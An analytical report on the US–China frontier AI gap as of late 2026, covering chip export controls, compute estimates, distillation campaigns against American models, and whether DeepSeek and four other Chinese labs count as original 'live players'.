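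The finding weakens the claim that American controls keep the best chips away from Chinese developers, but it shows that better chips don't reliably produce a better model. The newest Z.ai weights that DePue could read match Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, so GLM-5.2 was probably produced on Hopper chips too. GLM-5.2 scored four points higher on the ECI than MiniMax's M3, which came out two weeks earlier and shows traces of Blackwell.

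### How much compute each side has

In 2025 IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the United States had about five times China's AI supercomputing capacity. It also reported that Chinese technology companies repeatedly named the chip shortage as their biggest bottleneck. In a separate analysis, IFP estimated that unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200 chip would reduce the American advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 to one, depending largely on Chinese demand. The top of that range is above five to one, so the two estimates evidently measure different things and can't be compared as a before and after.

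The more useful figures for comparing companies come from the Center for Technology & Statecraft, which estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will each end 2026 with five times the compute of ByteDance's research team and more than 36 times DeepSeek's. The table adds what is known about individual Chinese developers, mostly from DePue. The chip counts cover only final training runs and are highly uncertain.

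| Developer | Hardware traces in its newest readable weights | Chips for the final run: best estimate (range) | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | – | – | About 36,000 Blackwell chips going into a Malaysian site for its use |
| DeepSeek | Blackwell | V4-Pro: 2,000–2,500 (750–6,000) | Reported using 2,048 Hopper chips for V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Blackwell | K3: 2,000–3,000 (1,000–8,000) | Cancelled a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia |
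| Ant | Blackwell | Ling-3.1-flash: 1,100–1,650 (400–6,500) | Its August model still showed Hopper traces |
| MiniMax | Blackwell | M3: 500–600 (200–2,000) | – |
| Alibaba | Hopper | – | Reportedly used Nvidia chips in Malaysia through another company |
| Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun | Hopper | – | – |
| Meituan | No Nvidia traces | – | Says it trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips |

ByteDance's Malaysian site alone would hold at least twelve times as many chips as DePue's best estimate for K3's final run.

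### Export controls in December 2026

Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but not consistently. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule for licensing chip exports worldwide. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In May 2026 Washington reportedly extended its licence requirements to Chinese-owned buyers outside China, though they could still rent chips.

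A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts renting too. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced American chips to a data centre if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. KIberblick puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop companies from using remote computing to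 get round the existing restrictions.

The threshold is low compared with what a large training run needs. On DePue's best estimates, 330 B200s would take one to just over two years to train K3, but only three to five months to train M3. Developers can still spread experiments and serving across small, unconnected data centres, but splitting a single training run that way is much harder. The rule therefore mainly threatens large training runs, the one use of compute that developers can usually protect in a shortage.

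Moonshot has cancelled its $150 million Indonesian deal, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, another Blackwell chip. At that price, $150 million would buy about 21 million hours, three to seven times as many as K3's final run probably took. The deal's actual price may have been quite different, but the lost computing time is clearly more than one training run would use.

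A few days after the rule took effect, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six other firms, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. To sell them any item covered by American export rules, suppliers now need a licence, which the department will normally refuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed routed restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China.

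The listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not allege that any took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Alibaba says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will fight the decision (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026). The listing of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, may matter more to Alibaba's research. Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times.

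It is too early to measure the effect of these steps. The public can comment on the rental rule until 19 January 2027, the 90-day period for existing data centres runs until mid-February, and nobody yet knows how many licences the department will grant.

### Chinese chips

Chinese developers can reduce their dependence on Nvidia by using chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and the easiest place to start is serving models to users. Many separate machines can each run a copy of the model, so a fault in one affects few people. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results continually, so weak connections or unreliable software can delay the whole run.

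DeepSeek has released code for serving its models on Huawei chips, so other companies can do the same. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that strong open-weight models in China have started to run on Huawei and Cambricon chips, and that developers have begun to train some models on domestic chips. *After DeepSeek-V4* (Weijin, 2026) notes that DeepSeek cut V4's price steeply even before it had the large clusters of Huawei Ascend 950 chips it expected in the second half of the year. Meituan's claim to have trained LongCat-2.0 without Nvidia chips fits DePue's results, but LongCat has not led the Chinese field.

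Serving users on Huawei chips would free Nvidia chips for research, so domestic chips could help at the frontier even if nobody trained a leading model on them. How much they help depends on how many chips Huawei can make and how many of the freed Nvidia chips Chinese developers are still allowed to rent.

### Evidence that training compute matters less

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provides evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that a model's ability does not depend mainly on the size of its final training run, so a developer with few chips may still be able to catch up. He writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform*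 (backslashN, 2026), that total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score.

Some Chinese developers could manage a run of that size. About 8,000 B200s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and the 35 per cent efficiency that DePue uses. The chips going into ByteDance's Malaysian site could do the same in about three weeks. On similar assumptions, K3's final run took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

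There are two reasons to think chips still matter. First, Kaplan's figure covers most Claude models, and the exceptions may be the ones at the frontier. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir_Nesov points out that the figure is consistent with larger runs for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, and guesses that the models below the limit include Opus 4.5 to 4.8. Second, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits the other evidence, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. Anthropic has more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek, but most of its final runs were probably at most about twelve times as large as V4-Pro's. Much of its extra compute must therefore go into experiments, serving and training more models.

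Better algorithms also help followers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets a reduction of 16 to 60 times by looking only at the models that reached each level with the least compute. If a follower has R times less training compute than the leader, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the follower's lag in years is:

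lag = log R / log g

The table applies this to the estimated compute gaps for ByteDance and DeepSeek.

| Leader's compute advantage | Lag if g = 6 | Lag if g = 16 | Lag if g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times (ByteDance) | 11 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 36 times (DeepSeek) | 24 months | 16 months | 10 months |

On this simple model, a shortage of chips delays a developer by a roughly constant amount but does not permanently prevent it from reaching any given level. The delay grows if the leaders' compute advantage grows. DeepSeek's actual lag on the ECI in August 2026 was six to eight months, shorter than any of the three predictions for it. This is partly because the gap in training compute is smaller than the gap in total compute, and partly because of DeepSeek's own efficiency methods. Distillation may also have contributed. MIRI's higher rates may already include distillation, because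 some of the most efficient models may have learned from stronger ones.

### Distillation through a public service

A developer can distil a rival's model without having its weights by signing up as a customer, sending the model large numbers of prompts and keeping the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes several ways to use them. The simplest is to train another model to reproduce the answers. A developer can also have the stronger model write thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, or grade the weaker model's attempts at them. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and asked it to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. This gave DeepSeek worked examples for training its own reasoning models.

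Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says Chinese labs therefore buy access from resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. A single distillation prompt, such as a request to act as a data analyst, can look ordinary, but it becomes suspicious when coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

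In February 2026, Anthropic accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of using roughly 24,000 accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

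Outsiders can't check the account records behind these claims. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the case to argue for export controls. But it gives specific grounds, including data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to individual DeepSeek researchers. According to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. None of the three companies Anthropic accused had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

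In September 2026, Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International. That is twelve times its earlier figure, though some of the increase may come from better detection.

The February figures don't match the companies' ranking on capability tests. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, yet the model it released that June scored lowest on the ECI among the five Chinese developers' best models. DeepSeek accounted for less than one per cent. This suggests that what a company does with the answers matters more than how many it collects. It doesn't show that distillation is useless, because exchanges differ in value and DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI. Anthropic says that the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, while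 Nathan Lambert thinks that distillation contributed relatively little to K3. There isn't yet enough public evidence to determine how large the contribution is.

### Can a distilling developer overtake its source?

A model trained only to imitate another will usually end up somewhat worse, because its training rewards it for giving the same answers, including the wrong ones. Imitation also takes time. MiniMax's switch shows that a developer can start collecting a new model's answers within a day of its release, but the developer then has to train and test its own model. It also can't learn from a model that the leaders haven't released.

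This limit is weaker when a developer uses the stronger model as a grader. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, so a model that makes many attempts and learns from the best of them can become better than its grader at the task. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can sometimes replace the grader. A developer can also learn different skills from different American models. K3's wins over Fable 5 on some benchmarks are therefore unsurprising, whether or not it learned from Claude.

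Overtaking the leaders in every area is harder. The follower would have to make discoveries that the leaders haven't made, at least as fast as the leaders make new ones. This requires experiments, which a shortage of chips restricts. Distillation helps indirectly by reducing the compute needed to catch up, which leaves more for original research. But large-scale distillation also uses chips, as Anthropic points out.

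### What happens if access is cut off

In October 2026, DeepSeek researchers estimated that their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to American models for distillation, according to The News International, which does not give its source. If they are right, distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months. A nine-month lag would be about as long as the one Zvi Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek had when it released R1, and R1 still led other developers to change their plans.

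The American companies' defences appear to be working already. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026, but has delayed it. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that better safeguards against distillation are part of the reason. The new limits on renting chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, the delay to GLM-5.5 will have hurt Z.ai less than it seems.

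Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. KIberblick calculates that Kimi K4 would then not arrive until mid-2027. Slower releases increase the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. If every flagship arrives five months behind the frontier, as K3 roughly did, the lag grows to 11 months by the time the next one arrives when releases are six months apart, and to 17 months when they are a year apart. Improved versions such as K3.1 Pro would keep the lag below those figures.

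These reports rely on anonymous insiders, who may exaggerate the damage to explain a late product or influence policy. Two companies could also fall behind their plans for ordinary technical reasons. Still, both accounts describe effects one would expect from losing compute and distillation at the same time.

### Will the gap widen or close?

The most prominent recent forecast of a wider gap is in Tom's Hardware, where Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation. The figure probably comes from the DeepSeek researchers' estimate, which the press had reported a day earlier, so it is probably not an independent forecast. It also assumes that DeepSeek can no longer use distillation at all.

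Another argument for a wider gap is that the leaders' own models now speed up their research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR and concludes that Anthropic has probably passed the point at which AI doubles its rate of progress. If the leaders' pace on the ECI doubled from 14 to 28 points a year and Chinese developers stayed at 14, the gap would widen by 14 points a year. The backward lag would not show this at first. Chinese developers can also use AI in their research, including American models, but their own models are weaker and they have fewer chips to run them on.

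Forecasts that the gap will close mostly extend the trend of mid-2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the performance gap fell to 6 per cent in June, from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the year before. China Daily reported in October that it had fallen to 3 per cent. Bloomberg's analysts contrasted China's efficient approach with America's heavy use of compute and said it was not yet clear which worked better. These percentages are hard to convert into a lag in months, and all of them predate Fable 5.2 and the new limits on renting chips.

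The gap could also close because the leaders choose to slow down. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs set common limits and not pass them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If the leaders did slow down, the current lag would be a poor guide to how soon Chinese developers would catch up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish between capabilities that China develops with its own compute, talent and data and those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. A developer that relied mainly on distillation would slow down soon after the leaders did, while one with strong research of its own would keep closing the gap.

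If the leaders don't slow down, the gap is more likely to widen than to close in the first half of 2027. The leaders made a large jump in November, two of the best Chinese developers expect delays, and the new rule makes large training runs abroad harder. After that, the outlook depends on how strictly Washington enforces the rule and how quickly Huawei can supply good chips. This does not mean Chinese developers can never catch up. The restrictions could also change which companies lead in China, because they affect some more than others. ByteDance and Moonshot have the most to lose from the limits on chips abroad, and Z.ai has already had trouble with the safeguards against distillation. A company that can train on Chinese chips would gain on all three.

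## Whether DeepSeek is a live player

People who disregard most Chinese developers often make an exception for DeepSeek. Its rank doesn't justify the exception, so the best argument for it is that DeepSeek does original work while the others copy. Samo Burja's distinction between live and dead players is one way to test that claim.

### Live and dead players

Burja, who writes about how institutions rise and decay, distinguishes live players from dead players in his *Great Founder Theory*. A live player is a person or tightly coordinated group "able to do things they have not done before". A dead player is "working off a script, incapable of doing new things". The distinction is meant to help with prediction. A dead player's past is a good guide to its future, but a live player may respond to new circumstances in a way it never has before. Fortune (2023) reports Burja's views on Elon Musk,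 Sam Altman and Peter Thiel as examples. Burja thinks that repeating Musk's success with Tesla would require thinking about the potential of batteries, not about car companies.

One commenter on Burja's LessWrong post *live versus dead players* objected that originality is a matter of degree, that an actor following a script can still have considerable impact, and that Burja gave no evidence that only tightly coordinated groups do new things. Another defended a sharp line because a few actors have far more impact than the rest. The first replied that such a line would separate only the most original actors from everyone else, but that Burja had counted Russia as live for doing something that was new only for modern-day Russia.

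The same problem arises with AI companies. On the loose standard, almost any developer that has learned to build reasoning models is live. On the strict one, perhaps only two or three companies in the world are. A standard between these extremes can use four questions:

1. Has the developer originated methods that others have adopted?
2. Can it change course?
3. Does it have the money, chips and staff to act on new ideas?
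4. Is it trying to reach the frontier?

Adoption by rivals is better evidence than novelty alone, because a rival that builds a method into its flagship model risks money on it. The fourth question goes beyond Burja's definition. A company could be very inventive in video or robotics and still have no interest in building the most capable general models.

### V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token, while one shared expert handles every token. V3 therefore needs about as much computation as an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters, although the chips still have to hold all 671 billion in memory. Google researchers had built mixture-of-experts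 models years earlier. DeepSeek's contribution was to use many small experts instead of a few large ones and to find a better way to spread tokens evenly among them.

DeepSeek also reduced the memory that long texts require. To generate each token, a model uses two sets of numbers, keys and values, which it stores for every earlier token in every layer in what is called the KV cache. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in V2 and kept it in V3. This method stores one short compressed list of numbers per token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it. Moonshot later used the same method in Kimi K2, whose design closely follows V3's.

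The well-known training cost of $5.6 million comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of use of Nvidia H800 chips, or about 57 days on its 2,048 chips, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers V3's main training run, further training to handle longer texts, and post-training. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek stated at the time, earlier research and experiments. Buying the chips would have cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

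The $5.6 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of what repeating the run would cost someone who already knew how. It is good evidence of efficient training, but it is little help in estimating how much DeepSeek spent learning to train so efficiently.

### Reinforcement learning in R1

DeepSeek published a working method for training a reasoning model. OpenAI had released such a model earlier without publishing its method. DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without any worked examples of reasoning. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems, and automatic checks rewarded correct answers in the required format. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek added several thousand worked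 examples at the start and further rounds of training later.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), came from a paper that DeepSeek researchers had published in February 2024. Reinforcement learning needs some standard for deciding whether an answer was better than expected. The usual method trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward serves as the standard:

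advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The four advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the first and fourth answers slightly more likely and the other two slightly less likely, with a limit on how far one step can change the model.

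If only the first answer were correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct answer would get an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a correct answer has a stronger effect when correct answers are rare. If all four were correct or all four wrong, no answer would differ from the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question.

Other developers adopted and modified GRPO. Alibaba used it to train Qwen3 and later proposed a version that adjusts whole answers instead of individual tokens. ByteDance and Tsinghua University published a version that discards questions on which every answer gets the same reward. DeepSeek has changed it too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on its newest design, describes subtracting the group's mean but mentions no division by the standard deviation. Without that division, the advantages in the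 first example are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5.

### Attention in V3.2 and V4

Reasoning models write a great deal before they answer, and agents repeatedly reread long records of their own work, so handling long texts has become more important. But in ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens.

In V3.2, DeepSeek added a small, fast component that scores all the earlier tokens, so that the main attention step uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when the experimental version came out in September 2025 (DeepSeek, 2026). Z.ai later built this sparse attention into GLM-5.

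V4 compresses the cache before selecting from it. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 describes two kinds of layer, which alternate through most of the model. Layers with compressed sparse attention merge the cache entries of every four tokens into one and then select the most relevant merged entries. Layers with heavily compressed attention merge the entries of every 128 tokens and use all the merged entries. Every layer also uses the most recent tokens uncompressed. For a text of a million tokens, a compressed sparse layer in V4-Pro selects 1,024 of about 250,000 merged entries, while a heavily compressed layer has about 7,800. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's computation for each new token and 10 per cent of its cache.

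Other parts of V4 began outside DeepSeek. Most language models add each layer's output to a running total that passes through the whole network. ByteDance researchers proposed Hyper-Connections, which keep several running totals and learn how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. If the mixing strengthened the signal by 5 per cent at each of V4-Pro's 61 layers, the signal would be about 20 times stronger by the end. DeepSeek's version restricts the mixing step to averaging the totals, so it can't amplify them.

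V4's training still ran into sudden failures. DeepSeek found two techniques that prevented them, but says in the V4 report that it doesn't fully understand why they work. A company following another developer's recipe would be less likely to encounter problems that nobody had explained.

### V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September 2026, less than five months after the preview of V4, and changed the overall design again. A language model first processes the prompt and then generates its answer one token at a time. An agent's prompts are usually much longer than its answers, so processing them can account for much of the cost of running it. V4.1-Flash splits its 40 layers evenly into an encoder and a decoder. The decoder takes its long-range cache directly from the encoder's final output, so all but the last 128 tokens of a prompt can skip the decoder. This nearly halves the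 work of processing a long prompt. The model has 552 billion parameters, not counting a separate 196-billion-parameter memory, and uses 8 billion of them for each input token and 16 billion for each output token.

DeepSeek credits an earlier design, YOCO, as its inspiration. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) also traces the encoder-decoder split to earlier models and notes that the split saves no cache memory by itself. The savings come from sharing cache entries between layers and storing them at lower precision. The long-range cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 gigabytes for a million tokens, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs.

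Other researchers are building on the design. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026), published two months later, tests models of this type that run their encoder or decoder eight times. But this is early interest, and no rival is known to have used the design in a flagship model.

V4.1-Flash also took less compute to train than V4-Pro: about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for its main training run, compared with 10²⁵, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. In DeepSeek's own tests, the two base models were about equally good at knowledge, reasoning and coding, and V4.1-Flash was 5 to 10 per cent better on held-out tests. If those results are accurate, DeepSeek matched V4-Pro with less than half the compute.

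DeepSeek therefore passes the first test easily. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have all built DeepSeek's methods into important models.

### Flexibility, means and ambition

DeepSeek has also shown that it can change course. V4.1-Flash drops heavily compressed attention, which DeepSeek had introduced only in April. For V4, DeepSeek replaced a stage of its earlier training process with one in which a single model learns from more than ten specialist models trained in-house. The company has also expanded beyond text-only models into models that process images, and into products. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* that the team behind DeepSeek Harness, its agent software, advertised about 150 engineering jobs in September.

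DeepSeek also began taking outside money. Its first round raised roughly 50 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from CATL, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). The retailer JD.com and the games company NetEase also invested. Demand for the second round rose after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, and on 22 October China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) still described that round as unfinished. Most of the new money therefore arrived too late to affect any model DeepSeek has released.

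Chips limit DeepSeek more than money does, because it has only a small fraction of the leading American companies' compute. It charges twice as much at busy times to balance demand, which suggests it is short of chips for serving users too.

Liang's control makes DeepSeek the kind of tightly coordinated group Burja had in mind, but it also makes the company's originality depend on him. Burja thought Apple changed when Tim Cook succeeded Steve Jobs. A stock market listing could also pressure DeepSeek to earn more from what it already has. Liu mentions reports that DeepSeek might apply to list as early as the end of 2026, though the company had not confirmed them.

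DeepSeek says its goal is "world-leading general artificial intelligence", but such statements are easy to make, and its product plans are better evidence of its ambition. It describes V4.1-Flash as the smallest model in a new family designed to scale up, and has named the next member, V4.1-Pro. It has begun phasing out V4-Pro and sends requests for that model to V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek released an updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October, and its entry in the December rankings was still a Flash model.

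DeepSeek hasn't announced V4.1-Pro's size. If the size ratio between Pro and Flash were the same as in V4, V4.1-Pro would have about 3.1 trillion parameters, slightly more than Kimi K3. Training it on the same amount of data would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, within the range estimated for K3. DeepSeek could carry out such a run even with its limited chips.

### The case against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's recent record on capability is much less impressive. Almost 16 months passed between the releases of V3 and V4 (DeepSeek, 2026). Both DeepSeek and CAISI estimated that V4-Pro still trailed the frontier. Kimi K3 overtook V4-Pro within three months.

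DeepSeek's next model, V4.1-Flash, was cheaper rather than bigger. Outside busy hours, it costs $0.003 per million cached input tokens, $0.15 per million other input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. An agent could reread a cached 200,000-token record 100 times for six cents in input charges. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, concludes from early outside tests that the model's advantage is value for money, not a clear lead in intelligence.

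DeepSeek's own results, in per cent, point the same way:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding agents) | 89.1 | 88.8 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 43.3 | 34.4 | 17.7 | 30.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 51.8 | 39.9 | 12.6 | 31.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.4 | 94.1 | 92.9 | 90.9 |
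| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 56.3 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 36.8 |

V4.1-Flash comes first on the two coding tests where every model does well, but by tiny margins. On the harder versions of Terminal-Bench, it beats K3 but falls well behind Opus 5. Six weeks later, Moonshot reported that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, scored more than twice as high as V4.1-Flash on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

DeepSeek also acknowledges in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that the model's post-training involved "no algorithmic innovation". The team used an established method with more data, practice tasks and attempts. Agents get many of their skills from post-training, so DeepSeek was following existing methods, either its own or others', in an area that matters a great deal at the frontier.

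A sceptic could even say that DeepSeek follows its own script of making each model cheaper to run than the last. It has cut the long-range cache per token 437-fold since its first model. This is remarkable, but it is steady progress in one direction, and the biggest change of direction in these years, the move to reasoning models, came from OpenAI.

### Originality and rank

These criticisms mostly concern DeepSeek's rank, but a live player doesn't have to be first. A company can invent good methods and still trail rivals that have far more chips. It can also lead mainly by scaling up known methods, which is how Nathan Lambert thinks Moonshot built K3.

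Low cost and high capability are also more closely linked than the criticism suggests. If a developer halves the compute needed for a given result, it can run twice as many experiments or train a larger model on the same chips. Efficient methods are most useful to the developers with the fewest chips, so it makes sense for DeepSeek to specialise in them.

It is also too early to judge the new design by its smallest model, V4.1-Flash. That model is weak on some of the tests that demand expert knowledge, where a larger model should help most. In the V4 family, the larger model scored 57.9 per cent on a test of factual recall and the smaller one 34.1 per cent. V4.1-Pro will therefore be a fairer test of whether DeepSeek can use its ideas to build more capable models. If it trails the frontier by eight months, as CAISI found V4-Pro did, the view that efficiency will eventually bring DeepSeek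 to the frontier will be much harder to defend.

The objection about a script is stronger, because no method described here gave DeepSeek's models an important ability that the best American models lacked. R1-Zero came closest by showing publicly that reinforcement learning alone could produce long, effective reasoning, but o1 could already reason. DeepSeek is a live player in that it invents methods and changes its plans, but it has not yet shown that it can choose where the frontier moves.

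### The same questions for four other developers

**Moonshot AI** has the best claim to equal treatment. An optimiser decides how to change a model's parameters after each batch of training data. The changes to a block of parameters are often strong in a few directions and very weak in the rest. The Muon optimiser makes them about equally strong, so strengths of 10 and 0.1 in two directions both become roughly 1. The model then also learns from patterns that would otherwise have almost no effect. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024 and used it on small models. In February 2025 Moonshot researchers showed how to use it on much larger ones, mainly by gradually shrinking the parameters during training and rescaling the changes so that settings for the standard optimiser still worked.

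DeepSeek adopted Muon for most of V4, including both of Moonshot's adjustments, and cites the Moonshot paper. Moonshot has also changed course, from focusing on long documents to building reasoning models and agents. It has less money than DeepSeek and relied on chips abroad that it may now lose, but its K3 model outscored DeepSeek's best model. Moonshot passes all four tests about as clearly as DeepSeek.

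**ByteDance** passes the first test too. Its work on Hyper-Connections was the starting point for an important part of DeepSeek's V4. In the V4 report, DeepSeek also names ByteDance's Comet, a method for letting chips calculate and exchange data at the same time, as an inspiration for its own software. ByteDance has far more compute than DeepSeek, but its aim and results are in doubt because much of its best-known work is in video and its language models lack independent scores.

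**Alibaba** has plenty of money, and its models have led the Chinese field several times. It has published useful work on reinforcement learning, and it changed its long-standing policy of open releases by keeping some of its best models closed. But its best-known training method is a modification of DeepSeek's GRPO, and there is less evidence that rivals have built Alibaba's methods into their flagship models than there is for DeepSeek's.

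**Z.ai** is the weakest case of the four. GLM-5 relied on DeepSeek's sparse attention, but DeepSeek cites GLM-5 for a training method that doesn't have to wait for the slowest answers in a batch, and uses a similar system for V4.1-Flash. Z.ai also changed its plans quickly when GLM-5.5 ran late, and released GLM-5.4 instead. If independent tests confirm Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.4's new design, the company will have a much better claim to originality.

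| Developer | Methods adopted by others | Change of course | Means | Aims at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Strong: latent attention, GRPO, sparse attention | Strong: new designs in April and September 2026 | New money, few chips | Yes, but V4.1-Pro is still to come |
| Moonshot AI | Strong: large-scale use of Muon | Strong: from long documents to reasoning and agents | Less money, chips abroad at risk | Yes: K3 and K3.1 Pro |
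| ByteDance | Good: Hyper-Connections, Comet | Little evidence | Strongest of the five | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Some: variant of GRPO | Some: from open to closed models | Strong | Yes: Qwen |
| Z.ai | Some: training without waiting for slow answers | Some: GLM-5.4 in place of GLM-5.5 | Moderate | Yes: GLM |

Judging originality by published methods favours companies that publish. DeepSeek explains its work in unusual detail, so its originality is easy to see and its methods are easy to adopt. ByteDance or Alibaba may have inventions they keep secret, as the American leaders do, so a weak entry in the table could reflect secrecy rather than a lack of ideas.

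### What this means for the DeepSeek exception

DeepSeek probably has the strongest record of published invention among Chinese developers, but others also invent methods, and DeepSeek borrows from them. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used DeepSeek's attention method, and DeepSeek's V4 used Moonshot's work on Muon and an idea from ByteDance.

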